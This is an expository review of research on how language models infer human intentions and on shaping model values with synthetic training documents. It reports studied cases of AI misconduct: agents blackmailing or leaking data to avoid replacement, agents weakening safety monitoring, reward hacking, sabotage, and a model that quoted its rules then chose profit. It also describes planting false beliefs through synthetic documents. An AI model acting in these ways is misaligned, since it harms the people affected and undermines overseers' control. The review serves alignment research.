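The models built coloured structures on a grid by listing coordinates. In a typical instruction, the speaker asks for three blue blocks in front of the existing ones, then "two blocks" to the left of the new tower. The speaker doesn't say what colour the last two should be, but most people would use blue again. Each model received 20 instructions from each of two speakers, and 12 of each 20 left out a colour or a number. The usual guess about the missing detail was always right for a speaker called Pragmatic Pia, but it was right in only four of the 12 cases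 for Literal Lisa, with whom only what she said was reliable. After every attempt, the model learned what the speaker had wanted.

All three models filled Pia's gaps as intended most of the time, without examples or advice. The next table shows how often they made the usual guess with each speaker.

| Model | With Pia | With Lisa |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 92.4% | 92.4% |
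| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.8% | 70% |

Claude kept treating Lisa exactly like Pia. GPT and Gemini made the usual guess less often with Lisa, and their other guesses looked random. In an earlier study with the same instructions, some people also switched to guessing seemingly at random, while others kept the usual guess but became less confident.

The models also rated their confidence from 1 to 4. When instructions were incomplete, GPT's ratings were 0.6 points lower with Lisa than with Pia, Gemini's were 0.28 lower and Claude's were 0.1 lower. People showed a larger difference than any of the models. When instructions were complete, the speaker made no difference to the models' ratings, so the models had correctly linked the problem to what Lisa left out. Gemini also continued to treat instructions as suspect after it moved from Lisa to Pia, which people rarely did.

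In a second experiment, the models could ask one question per instruction and receive a correct answer. A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and a question cost 5. Asking and then building correctly is worth 5 points. Guessing with a probability p of being right is worth, on average,

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

so it pays to ask only if p is below 0.75. With Pia, p is close to 1 and a model should not ask. With Lisa, the usual guess has a p of 1/3 and loses 3.3 points on average, so a model that has worked out what she is like should ask every time.

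| Model | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% |

None of the models did this. Gemini asked about almost every gap, whoever was speaking, and wasted nearly 60 points on Pia. GPT hardly asked anything and asked Lisa no questions, although its confidence ratings in the first experiment had reflected uncertainty about her most clearly. A builder that never asked and always made the usual guess would have got 80% right, so GPT would have done better by ignoring that uncertainty.

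The comparison with people is only rough, because they received no answers to their questions. Half of them still asked at least one, and that half asked questions on 37.1% of Lisa's instructions and 27.5% of Pia's.

The study is artificial. Each instruction followed only a sentence or two of context, and the only details left out were colour or number. Within those limits, it suggests that the models had learned a good default from text but adapted it poorly to a particular speaker. Afterwards, they described Lisa as leaving out more than Pia, although both left out the same amount.

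*CEMIR vs. FISER* (Hosseynzadeh, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of helping a model interpret household requests. It used 400 text-based scenes in which somebody does several things and then makes a request, which may be as vague as "Could you pass that?" One method had the model reason about the person's goal and then about what to do, and the other added stories and pictures generated from the same text. There was no significant difference between the methods with any of the four models tested, the largest of which was GPT-5. Performance depended mainly on the model's general ability and on how ambiguous the request was. The lack of difference between the methods makes sense if the useful expectations about people come from pretraining, because a picture generated from the text contains no new information about the person in it.

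### A picture of people that is too rational

Expectations learned from text may include people's mistakes about one another. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, tested this on five models from 2024, using choices13k, a collection of human choices between gambles. A gamble's expected value is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. Many people would take a sure $5 over a 50% chance of $12, even though the second option has a higher expected value of $6.

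The researchers asked the models to predict what people had chosen in 9,831 of these problems. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with always choosing the higher expected value, while people's actual choices had a correlation of 0.48. Its predictions greatly overstated how closely people follow expected value, and their correlation with the actual choices was only 0.61. Without step-by-step reasoning, its predictions were noisier and matched neither people nor expected value well. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its answers were less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

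Liu and colleagues then reversed the task. The models saw 47 choices between sets of sweets and ranked them by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet. Picking one sweet over two others, for example, is stronger evidence than picking it when nothing else is available. GPT-4o's ranking correlated with people's at 0.97, and at 0.87 when electric shocks replaced the sweets.

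These findings are consistent because people also overestimate how rational others are. GPT-4o had learned how people explain behaviour better than it had learned how people behave. Liu and colleagues suggest that editing removes mistakes from books and articles, so text may make people look more sensible than they are.

Sharing this bias can help a machine understand requests, since speakers expect listeners to interpret them as reasonable. It is a disadvantage when people act against their own interests, as when a smoker who wants to quit keeps smoking. But people have written a lot about craving and regret, so a language model may handle such weaknesses better than small errors in judging odds, which people seldom notice or describe. Fine-tuning can also correct the bias. Liu and colleagues mention earlier work in which a language model fine-tuned on choices13k predicted these choices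 about as well as specialised models.

*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) tested several generations of language models on classic psychology questions. The models were released up to early 2024 and included GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Larger and more advanced models gave more rational answers to questions about beliefs, such as estimating probabilities. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two of ten correctly, while Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten. On questions about preferences, such as attitudes to risk, the more advanced models' answers were less rational and more typically human. Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one of six questions, and Claude 3 Opus to four. However, the questions were about the models' own choices, which can differ from the choices they predict people will make.

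Later models have had mixed results on tests about people's goals. In the 2025 study by Ying and colleagues, OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, matched human judgements unevenly and often failed to combine a written rule with what the pictures showed. GPT-5.4 used evidence better than GPT-4o in the goal puzzles, but still imperfectly. Neither result shows whether the models of late 2026 still overestimate how carefully people weigh a gamble.

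### Knowing what people want and pursuing it

In a 2023 essay, *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett argued that language models should change how people think about AI risk. Early writers, including Yudkowsky, had stressed how hard it would be to specify human values well enough for a machine to tell good outcomes from bad ones. Barnett pointed out that GPT-4 could already do this about as well as most people, at least for outcomes described in ordinary language. He argued that one part of the problem had therefore turned out easier than expected, because developers could use a model to judge outcomes fairly well long before a very advanced AI existed. He did not claim that anyone had expected such an AI to remain ignorant of human values.

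Yudkowsky replied that Barnett had misread the early arguments, which were about getting human values into a system's preferences rather than its predictions. Rob Bensinger had drawn the same distinction ten years earlier in his essay *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. Byrnes also relies on this distinction when he mentions sociopaths who understand ethics but aren't moved by it.

The two sides are partly discussing different failures. The robot that cooked the family's pet did not know what the animal meant to the family, and a language model would have supplied that knowledge. Barnett's evidence shows that this kind of ignorance is now much easier to prevent, but it gives little reassurance about a robot that knows what the pet means to the family and cooks it anyway.

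Barnett and Yudkowsky disagree more directly about whether a language model's knowledge of human goals can be used to shape what a system pursues. A developer could have a language model judge another system's plans and reward the ones it approves. If the judge is good enough, Barnett's point addresses much of what worried Yudkowsky. But training would also reward any plan the judge wrongly approves, just as an agent rewarded by a classifier of social norms can learn to exploit the classifier's errors. A model's good answers to ordinary moral questions are weak evidence that it would judge plans reliably when the system proposing them has been trained to get its approval.

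Barnett's critics can also point out that a model's answers don't reliably predict its actions. In a small example, GPT-5.1 rated its confidence lower with Lisa but then didn't ask her any questions. In October 2026, ABC News reported OpenAI's account of agents that had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. An agent might do that because it misunderstood what the person meant, or because it understood and did it anyway. A better prior over human intentions would help only with the misunderstanding.

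## Training documents that set a model's expectations

A model trained on ordinary text picks up the writers' assumptions about people and AI systems. Developers who want a model to start from different expectations can add their own texts to its training data, usually *synthetic documents* written by another model. These may be news articles, lectures or short stories, and they can describe what the developers want from the model, how AI systems behave, or what users are trying to do. In 2026, several groups tested how much such documents change a model's behaviour and got very different results.

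### Making the documents

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) describes the usual procedure. Researchers start with several paragraphs about a world in which the claim they want to teach is true. A language model lists kinds of document that might exist in that world, generates specific ideas for each, writes the documents, and then criticises and revises them. The researchers mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages, because otherwise the trained model tends to bring up the new claim in unrelated conversations. They then train the target model on this mixture as in pretraining.

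Slocum and colleagues used this method to teach a model false claims, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The model applied these claims in tasks such as writing code for a smart oven. It mostly kept to them even when told that it had just been trained on something false. It kept less consistently to claims that contradicted basic knowledge. After training on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law, the model used the law in physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text that contained it. This is roughly what one would expect if the documents act as evidence and the model's earlier knowledge acts as a prior.

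Anthropic uses a similar procedure to teach its Claude models their constitution, the document that sets out how they should think and behave. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model first proposes about a hundred kinds of document, then splits them into several thousand narrower ones, such as a French podcast known for its scepticism about AI progress. Some of the documents criticise the constitution, as real commentary would. Kutasov and colleagues also converted the documents into conversations with the same content, and found that the documents taught the facts better. The researchers suggest that models are used to learning facts from documents, while a conversation full of unfamiliar facts may teach a model that the assistant makes things up.

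Developers can add documents at several stages of training. They can scatter them through pretraining, but then they have to train the model from the beginning. *Midtraining*, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that uses text chosen for a purpose, takes much less compute because developers can start from an existing model. *Fine-tuning*, later training on a smaller set of examples, then shapes how the model behaves in conversation, and many models go through reinforcement learning after that. Researchers also sometimes train a finished chat model on documents, as Slocum and colleagues did.

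### Two values from the same cheese

Fine-tuning examples, like requests, can be underspecified. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, used conversations in which an assistant prefers some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. An assistant might prefer them because it favours things that most people can afford, because it favours American things, or just because it likes those cheeses.

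The researchers wrote two versions of a *model spec*, a document that describes how developers want a model to behave. One explained the cheese preferences by affordability and the other by attachment to America. They generated documents discussing each spec and trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on each set. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese conversations. The first came to prefer more affordable options in areas such as art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The documents had a weaker effect without the cheese conversations.

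The cheese conversations fit both values equally well, just as the smoker's behaviour in the evenings fit several explanations. Training on the documents gives the model a prior that favours one value over the other.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment on six models and got less consistent results. Documents about America might make a model more pro-American by themselves, without changing what it learns from the cheese. To separate the two effects, the team calculated

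T(both) − T(cheese only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

where T is how strongly the model shows the value after each kind of training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives pro-American answers 20% of the time with neither, 30% with either one alone and 60% with both. Then 60 − 30 − 30 + 20 leaves 20 percentage points that only the combination explains.

Baines and colleagues tested six models on two values, making twelve cases. The result was clearly positive in six, marginally positive in one and not significant in five. The Llama model showed the effect for America but not for affordability. These results suggest that the effect depends a great deal on the model, but they don't cleanly refute the original finding, because Baines and colleagues had one training run per case and lacked some of the original materials.

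### Rules with and without reasons

Li and colleagues also tried their method on misaligned actions, meaning actions that go against what people want. In their test, a model handling a company's email discovers that the company may replace it. It can prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking confidential information or putting an employee in danger. The fine-tuning examples were simple conversations with a user and contained no such situations. The spec included an explanation of how fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence.

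| Training | Misaligned actions, Qwen2.5-32B | Misaligned actions, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor fine-tuning on the spec | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then the same fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

The documents also reduced the number of fine-tuning examples the models needed. Training on 41 million tokens of documents let Qwen2.5 reach comparable results with about 40 times less fine-tuning data. Qwen3 needed about 60 times less, or 10 times less if the examples included written reasoning. These figures don't count the documents as fine-tuning data.

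The advantage can disappear when fine-tuning data are plentiful. On Qwen3, fine-tuning with written reasoning eventually brought misaligned actions close to zero even without the documents. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method might add little for models that receive very large amounts of reasoning training. They also say harder tests are needed, since this one can't distinguish between two models that both score near zero.

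The team then used the method to compare three ways of writing a spec with the same five rules. One version stated only the rules, another added many detailed subrules, and the third instead explained the reasons behind each rule, at about the same length as the subrules. Adding either subrules or explanations reduced misaligned actions. The table shows how often the models misused their own safety rules to justify doing harm.

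| Version of the spec | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules and subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules and reasons | 2% | 0% |

Explaining the reasons for a rule may help because the rule's wording can allow an interpretation that its purpose rules out. Someone who knows why a company keeps its customers' data private will find it harder to argue that the privacy policy permits a leak.

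Kutasov and colleagues found a similar advantage in fine-tuning. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 examples in which an assistant turned down a chance to achieve its goal unethically. This training reduced misaligned actions on similar tests only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also discussed its values and obligations, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which users face an ethical dilemma and the assistant advises them, worked equally well. This result is more encouraging than success with near-copies of the test, because the model had to apply what it learned from advising others to its own actions.

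### Stories about AI systems that behave well

The internet contains many stories in which an AI turns against people. A model that has learned to predict these stories might behave like the AIs in them when it acts as an assistant. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and varying the text about AI in their training data.

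The researchers wrote 4,174 questions that put an AI in a difficult situation and offer it two actions. In one, the AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. For 2,671 of these questions, language models wrote thousands of documents about AI systems in similar situations. The AI chose the good action in some documents and the bad one in others, and the documents explained why it rejected the alternative. They made up about 1% of the training text. The remaining questions had no matching documents, so the researchers could use them to test whether any effect extended to new situations.

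| What the model read about AI | Bad choices, questions with matching documents | Bad choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus AI systems choosing badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus AI systems choosing well | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. Tice and colleagues suggest this is because a model that has read little about AI in dangerous situations doesn't learn what the good choice would be. The drop from 40% to 6% shows that the model did more than memorise answers. However, it only had to generalise from one set of two-option questions about AI safety to another.

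The researchers then gave all the models the same fine-tuning on ordinary conversations and preferences between answers. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on examples of good AI behavior chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text. The model trained on text about badly behaved AI also behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. The text about misconduct may have made misconduct easier for later training to target.

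Adding the documents only at the end of training gave most of the benefit. Without the instruction, the fine-tuned model that read good examples throughout its training chose badly 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for a model that read them only in an extra stage at the end, about 1% of its training. The documents reduced average scores on general ability tests by two to four percentage points. Tice and colleagues accept that choosing between two written options is much simpler than acting over a long task, which models this small can't do well.

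Kutasov and colleagues' work on Claude supports the idea that models fall back on such expectations. In one sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The researchers think that its safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations, had not taught it how to act as an agent with tools, so it treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories usually go. In another test, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI systems lowered the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Few of the stories related to blackmail, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations.

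### OpenAI's test of the same documents

Tice and colleagues published their documents, and OpenAI tried them on a more capable model. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model the company released in 2025. OpenAI trained one version on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) about AI systems choosing well, another on the same number of documents about AI systems choosing badly, and the third on neither set. All three then learned to reason through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and similar tasks. The researchers left out safety training so that it would not obscure the effect of the documents.

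On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the version with good examples scored best and the version with bad examples scored worst, as expected. All three versions scored much higher than in the original study, and the differences between them were smaller. The differences were smaller still on the questions without matching documents.

The researchers then tested the models on a range of more realistic conversations, including some based on real ChatGPT use that tended to provoke deception. Training on good or bad examples mostly had similar effects. The model trained on good examples did better on a blackmail scenario, and the one trained on bad examples did better on a set of problems about human well-being. Both scored at least as well as the model trained on neither. Average scores did not differ significantly between the three models on agentic tasks, such as coding problems that they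 could pass only by cheating.

OpenAI's researchers suggest that either kind of document may help the model learn good behaviour later simply by making AI misconduct a more prominent subject. This fits Tice and colleagues' finding that even the bad examples led to better behaviour after fine-tuning. If this is right, the documents affect a model partly through their topic, and the model does not simply copy the conduct they describe.

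### What a model expects of its users

All these documents are about how an AI should behave or does behave. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, instead changed what a model expects of the people who use it, which is much closer to a prior over human intentions. They started with 1,625 everyday uses of AI, drawn from public reports, and had a language model write four matching documents for each of thousands of outlines. The task, setting and type of document stayed the same, and only the users' main motive changed:

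- *Prosocial*: researchers review the literature to make findings available to others.
- *Self-advancing*: they do it to build expertise and further their careers.
- *Task-focused*: they just want a finished review.
- *Antisocial*: they leave out contrary evidence to mislead funders and harm their rivals.

The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of Qwen3-32B on each set, with about 12,400 documents per copy. They then had the models play a trust game. A model starts with $10 and decides how much to send to another player. The amount triples on the way, and the other player may return some of it. For example, if the model sends $4 and gets $5 back, it ends with $11 and the other player keeps $7.

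In some rounds, the model first saw a record of ten earlier exchanges in which the other player had either returned a fair amount or kept nearly everything. In other rounds, a random device with the same record decided how much to return, but the other player still kept the rest.

| Record and who decides the return | Prosocial model sends | Antisocial model sends |
|---|---|---|
| Fair, a person | about $8.60 | $7.30 |
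| Fair, a user of AI assistants | about $8.60 | $3.70 |
| Fair, a random device | $8.90 | $9.00 |
| Exploitative, a person | $4.30 | $0.08 |
| Exploitative, a random device | $5.40 | $7.19 |

The antisocial model's $0.08 transfer is sensible by itself, because a player who expects almost nothing back and wants to keep its money should send nothing. The evidence of distrust is that the model sent $7.19 to the device, which had an equally bad record. It also sent only half as much to AI users as to other people with the same fair record. The prosocial model may trust too much, since it sent $4.30 to someone who had repeatedly kept the money, but Kumar and colleagues caution that this could be generosity instead.

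The antisocial model was just as suspicious of ordinary requests, attributing bad intentions to 78% of harmless ones. No other model did so for more than 2%. One user, who had done a great deal for her husband over the past year, asked whether it would be wrong not to help him negotiate a discount on a car repair. The original model inferred that she wanted balance in the relationship. The antisocial model inferred that she was using the repair for "emotional leverage" to punish him.

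For requests that could have either a good or a bad purpose, the researchers also showed the models five earlier requests from the same person. An exploitative history raised the probability of a bad interpretation by 0.26 to 0.29 compared with a helpful history in the other models, but made no difference in the antisocial model. Despite its suspicion, the antisocial model helped considerably more with malicious requests than the original model did, and somewhat less with harmless ones.

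Real training data are unlikely to be so one-sided, so the researchers also diluted the antisocial documents with web text. When the documents made up 1% of the training tokens, the model agreed with 64.4% of the claims about antisocial users, compared with 13.3% after training on web text alone. The fine-tuning run was fairly short, so the documents were a far smaller share of all the text the model had been trained on. These percentages measure stated beliefs. The amount of money sent did not follow the share of antisocial documents as closely, and the 78% figure comes from training on the undiluted documents.

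As a check, Kumar and colleagues trained the same model on Tice and colleagues' documents about badly behaved AI. After this training, it agreed with only 7.8% of the claims about antisocial users and played the games differently. The effect therefore seems to come from the documents' descriptions of what people want, not just from training on text about bad behaviour. Most of the main results also appeared in a second model, OLMo, although its expectations in the trust game did not follow the same pattern.

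### Why the results differ

The studies differ in several ways at once, which makes them hard to compare.

| Study | Subject of the documents | Later training | Tests | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | The model's own spec | Examples of following the spec | Agent handling email | Large |
| Tice and colleagues | AI systems in difficult situations | General conversations and preferences | Two-option questions | Large |
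| OpenAI | The same | Reasoning, mathematics and coding | Questions, conversations and agent tasks | Small on questions, not consistent elsewhere |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Claude's constitution and stories | Conversations, then training against harmful behaviour | Blackmail and similar scenarios | Large |
| Kumar and colleagues | Users' motives | None for most tests | Games and user requests | Large |

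OpenAI and Tice and colleagues used the same collection of documents, so the content can't explain why OpenAI's results were weaker. Timing is unlikely to be the main reason, since Tice and colleagues found that documents added late still worked well. The number of documents may have mattered, but OpenAI used about as many tokens as Anthropic did in some of its successful experiments. The other possible explanations are the later training, the tests and the model itself. The tests explain only part of the weaker results, because the differences were smaller even on the original questions. But OpenAI's model scored so well on those questions that the documents had less room to improve it.

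Baines and colleagues provide the best evidence that later training matters. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships, and wrote documents about assistants that either follow a charter of fair rules or maximise profit. The largest model, with about 110 billion weights, trained on 190 million tokens of one kind of document or the other. It then learned from 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model trained on charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and the model trained on profit documents chose profit 92% of the time.

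The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. The charter model followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit model chose profit 46% of the time. In conversation, the charter model's answers still described the rules correctly and favoured them over profit.

Bayes' rule makes this less surprising. The 8,028 ambiguous examples carry no information about which motive is right. If the other 164 were independent, and each were only twice as probable under profit as under the charter, together they would multiply the odds in favour of profit by 2^164, or about 2 × 10^49. A learner would still favour the charter only if it had started out almost certain of it. Networks are not exact Bayesian learners, but the calculation shows why a few informative examples can outweigh a large collection of documents.

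Documents can still reduce the effect of contrary examples. When Baines and colleagues repeated Li and colleagues' email test on Qwen2.5 with 2% of the fine-tuning examples reversed, the model trained on documents took misaligned actions 31% of the time, compared with 65% for the model without them. With no reversed examples, the rate for the model trained on documents was 6%. With 20% reversed, it was 67%, about where it had started.

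The type of later training also matters. In the shipping world, replacing the fine-tuning examples with reinforcement learning on the same ambiguous tasks reduced the documents' effect from 34% to 8% in a model that answered without reasoning first. A version that did reason sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose profit. Kutasov and colleagues found that their documents' effect survived reinforcement learning, but they had chosen tasks that rewarded harmless behaviour. OpenAI's tasks rewarded correct mathematics and code, so the model was not rewarded for using what it had read about good conduct.

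Li and colleagues and Anthropic had more success than OpenAI in realistic scenarios, possibly because their documents described the model's own principles and the reasons for them, while OpenAI's were about fictional AI systems. But explanations may not be enough. Baines and colleagues left two of the charter's seven rules out of the fine-tuning examples to see whether the documents alone could teach them. The documents raised the largest model's success on these rules from 19% to 53%, but a smaller model's only from 26% to 37%. Both gains shrank when the documents described the two rules in general terms instead of giving worked examples.

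Research on reward hacking shows a similar limit. Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, found that documents that only discussed Claude's tendency to reward hack could increase or decrease how often it did so. Learning to reward hack can also lead a model to misbehave much more widely, and *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested whether documents could prevent this. About 56,000 documents presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, on the grounds that it helps developers find flaws, but they did not prevent the wider misbehaviour.

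The evidence on timing is mixed. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) added short first-person comments, based on a constitution, to about a tenth of the documents in a model's pretraining text. Models that read these comments from the start followed the constitution better and made better choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas than models that read them only near the end. Their advantage on the dilemmas was about 4 percentage points for a model with 1.7 billion weights and 19 points for one with 3 billion that also trained on five times as much text. Adding the comments only near the end was enough to help the models resist attempts to trick them into harmful answers. An early start may therefore matter more when a test is less like the training text, which would explain why Tice and colleagues saw little benefit from it on their questions.

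To decide between these explanations, researchers would have to vary one factor at a time in the same model. They could train one copy on Tice and colleagues' documents and another on documents about its own spec, then put both through OpenAI's reasoning training. If the documents' content is the main reason, the second copy should behave better in realistic tasks. If later training is the main reason, the effect should fade in both copies, but last longer if some of the reinforcement learning rewards good conduct. Adding the same documents from the start of pretraining would test whether timing matters. Researchers could also run OpenAI's conversation tests on Tice and colleagues' original models to see whether their documents ever had an effect outside two-option questions.

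Each version would need several training runs, because most of these studies had only one. Researchers would also have to check whether the models behaved well only because they recognised a test, a possibility OpenAI raises about documents on AI safety.

The expectations about users need a separate test, because Kumar and colleagues mostly measured them before any training beyond the documents. A developer could fine-tune the suspicious model on ordinary helpful conversations and see how far the 78% falls. It would be just as important to check whether the model had started to take a user's own history into account.

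## Learning what one particular person wants

Most passengers prefer a cheap, short flight, so a travel assistant that always recommends one will usually be right. But it will be wrong every time for a passenger who wants a long overnight flight to sleep on. Even accurate expectations about people only describe what is common, so the assistant has to learn from this passenger's own choices that they are an exception, and then stop relying on what most people want.

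### The flight recommendation task

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2026) measured how well language models do this. In each of five rounds, an assistant sees three flights, each with a departure time, duration, number of stops and price. It recommends one and then learns which one a simulated user chose. After each round, the researchers test the assistant on 100 new sets of three flights, without telling it the answers.

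Each user's reward function consists of four weights, one per feature. A weight can be −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, where −1 for price means a strong preference for low prices. The user multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up the results and picks the flight with the highest total. Four features with five possible weights each give 625 combinations, or 624 without the one in which every weight is 0.

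With only 624 possible users, a program can apply Bayes' rule exactly. This Bayesian assistant starts by treating them all as equally likely, and no system without extra information can be expected to do better. Guessing would score 33%.

| Assistant | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian assistant | 58% | 81% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Human participants | 39% | 47% |
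| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |

Most of the language models learned little after the first round, though Llama 3 70B was a partial exception. The human participants also fell far short of the Bayesian assistant. They served only 48 of the 624 users, so their scores are not exactly comparable with the others'.

### One round by hand

A smaller version with invented numbers shows how the update works. Suppose flights have only a price and a duration, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and each weight is −1, 0 or 1. That leaves eight possible users. Flight A is cheap and very long (price 0.1, duration 1.0), flight B is expensive and short (0.8, 0.2), and flight C is in between (0.5, 0.4). The user picks A.

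| What the user likes | Total for A | Total for B | Total for C | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | −0.1 | −0.8 | −0.5 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Cheap and long | 0.9 | −0.6 | −0.1 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Long | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Expensive and long | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Cheap and short | −1.1 | −1.0 | −0.9 | 1/8 | 0 |
| Short | −1.0 | −0.2 | −0.4 | 1/8 | 0 |
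| Expensive and short | −0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1/8 | 0 |
| Expensive | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1/8 | 0 |

The likelihood is 1 for the four users who would have picked A and 0 for the others, so each of those four has a probability of 1/4. The assistant now gives a probability of 3/4 to the user liking long flights. This is an odd conclusion about someone who just bought the cheapest ticket, and it comes from a prior in which liking long flights is as common as disliking them.

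Suppose a second assistant starts with a more realistic prior, in which each of the three remaining users who like long flights is a tenth as likely as the one who only wants a cheap flight. After the same choice, it assigns a probability of 1/1.3, or 77%, to the user who only wants a cheap flight.

The next three flights are D (price 0.2, duration 0.2), E (0.5, 0.9) and F (0.9, 0.3). Like the Bayesian assistant in the study, both assistants average the weights of the users they still consider possible and recommend the flight with the highest total. The first recommends E and the second recommends D. If the user picks E, the second assistant was wrong, but the choice rules out the cheap-only user, who would have picked D. Both assistants are then certain that the user likes long flights. The realistic prior would have given most customers a better recommendation in the second round, but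 it took one extra choice to correct for this customer.

### Why the language models stopped learning

*Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) reports that untrained models often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming everybody wants the cheapest option. Qiu and colleagues found that Gemma's accuracy fell as a user's preferences moved further from its own expectations. Neither giving it 30 rounds instead of five nor asking it to reason step by step helped.

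Part of the problem was that the models had trouble using what they had learned. When the researchers gave Gemma the Bayesian assistant's conclusions about the user in words, it still chose correctly only 38% of the time. Gemini's score rose from 51% to 57% when it only rated the user's preferences and an ordinary program used those ratings to pick the flight.

### Copying a teacher's uncertain guesses

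Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned three smaller models on 6,240 five-round conversations. In one version, which they call *oracle teaching*, the assistant always recommended the flight the user wanted. In the other, *Bayesian teaching*, it recommended whatever the Bayesian assistant would have, including its many early mistakes. The table shows final-round accuracy and results on two tasks the models had not trained on.

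| Model and task | Before training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on the Bayesian assistant's guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, flights | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama, flights | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen, flights | 37% | 53% | 68% |
| Gemma, hotels | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| Gemma, web shopping | 54% | 61% | 73% |

A likely reason is that in the first round the conversation contains no evidence of what the user likes. A model trained on correct answers therefore practises making choices it has no grounds for, while the Bayesian assistant's guesses always follow from what the user has done so far. The researchers also tested whether random mistakes in the training data would work as well. When they trained Gemma on correct answers with 40% replaced by random wrong ones, it reached only 45%.

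The shopping result matters most for practical use because the products were real, with written descriptions, and nobody could list all the possible preferences for a Bayesian program. Training directly on shopping data still worked better, at 84% for Gemma, but such data may be expensive to collect.

The researchers also tested the models on choices made by 500 people. The untrained models did well from the start because real travellers have predictable preferences, but these models did not improve as they saw more choices. The Bayesian-taught models did improve, and in at least some of the three model families they overtook the untrained versions. All the systems scored lower than they had with simulated users because people's choices did not always match their stated preferences.

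### Newer models and changing preferences

The flight study tested models from 2024 and early 2025, none of them trained to reason at length. The users in the study also never changed their minds. Tests from 2026 suggest that newer models update better but still make characteristic errors. *BayesBench* (2026) found that larger models were better at inferring hidden facts from evidence that arrived over several turns. In a task about coins, though, they could make extreme predictions where Bayes' rule gave moderate ones.

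*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) tested models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 on deciding whether to convict a defendant. The large models' beliefs correlated moderately with the correct posteriors. All the models departed from Bayes' rule in predictable ways, even when the researchers told them to follow it.

Real users' preferences also change. *HorizonBench* (2026) tested 25 models on long histories of users whose preferences sometimes changed, with five possible answers to each question. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, got 52.8% right. Ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing, partly because the test includes only questions that other models had answered wrongly without the history. The comparison within each model is more informative. All 25 did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, by an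 average of 2.7 percentage points. This difference is small, so changing preferences explain only a little of the test's difficulty. All three tests predate the models released in autumn 2026.

### Looking inside a Bayesian-taught model

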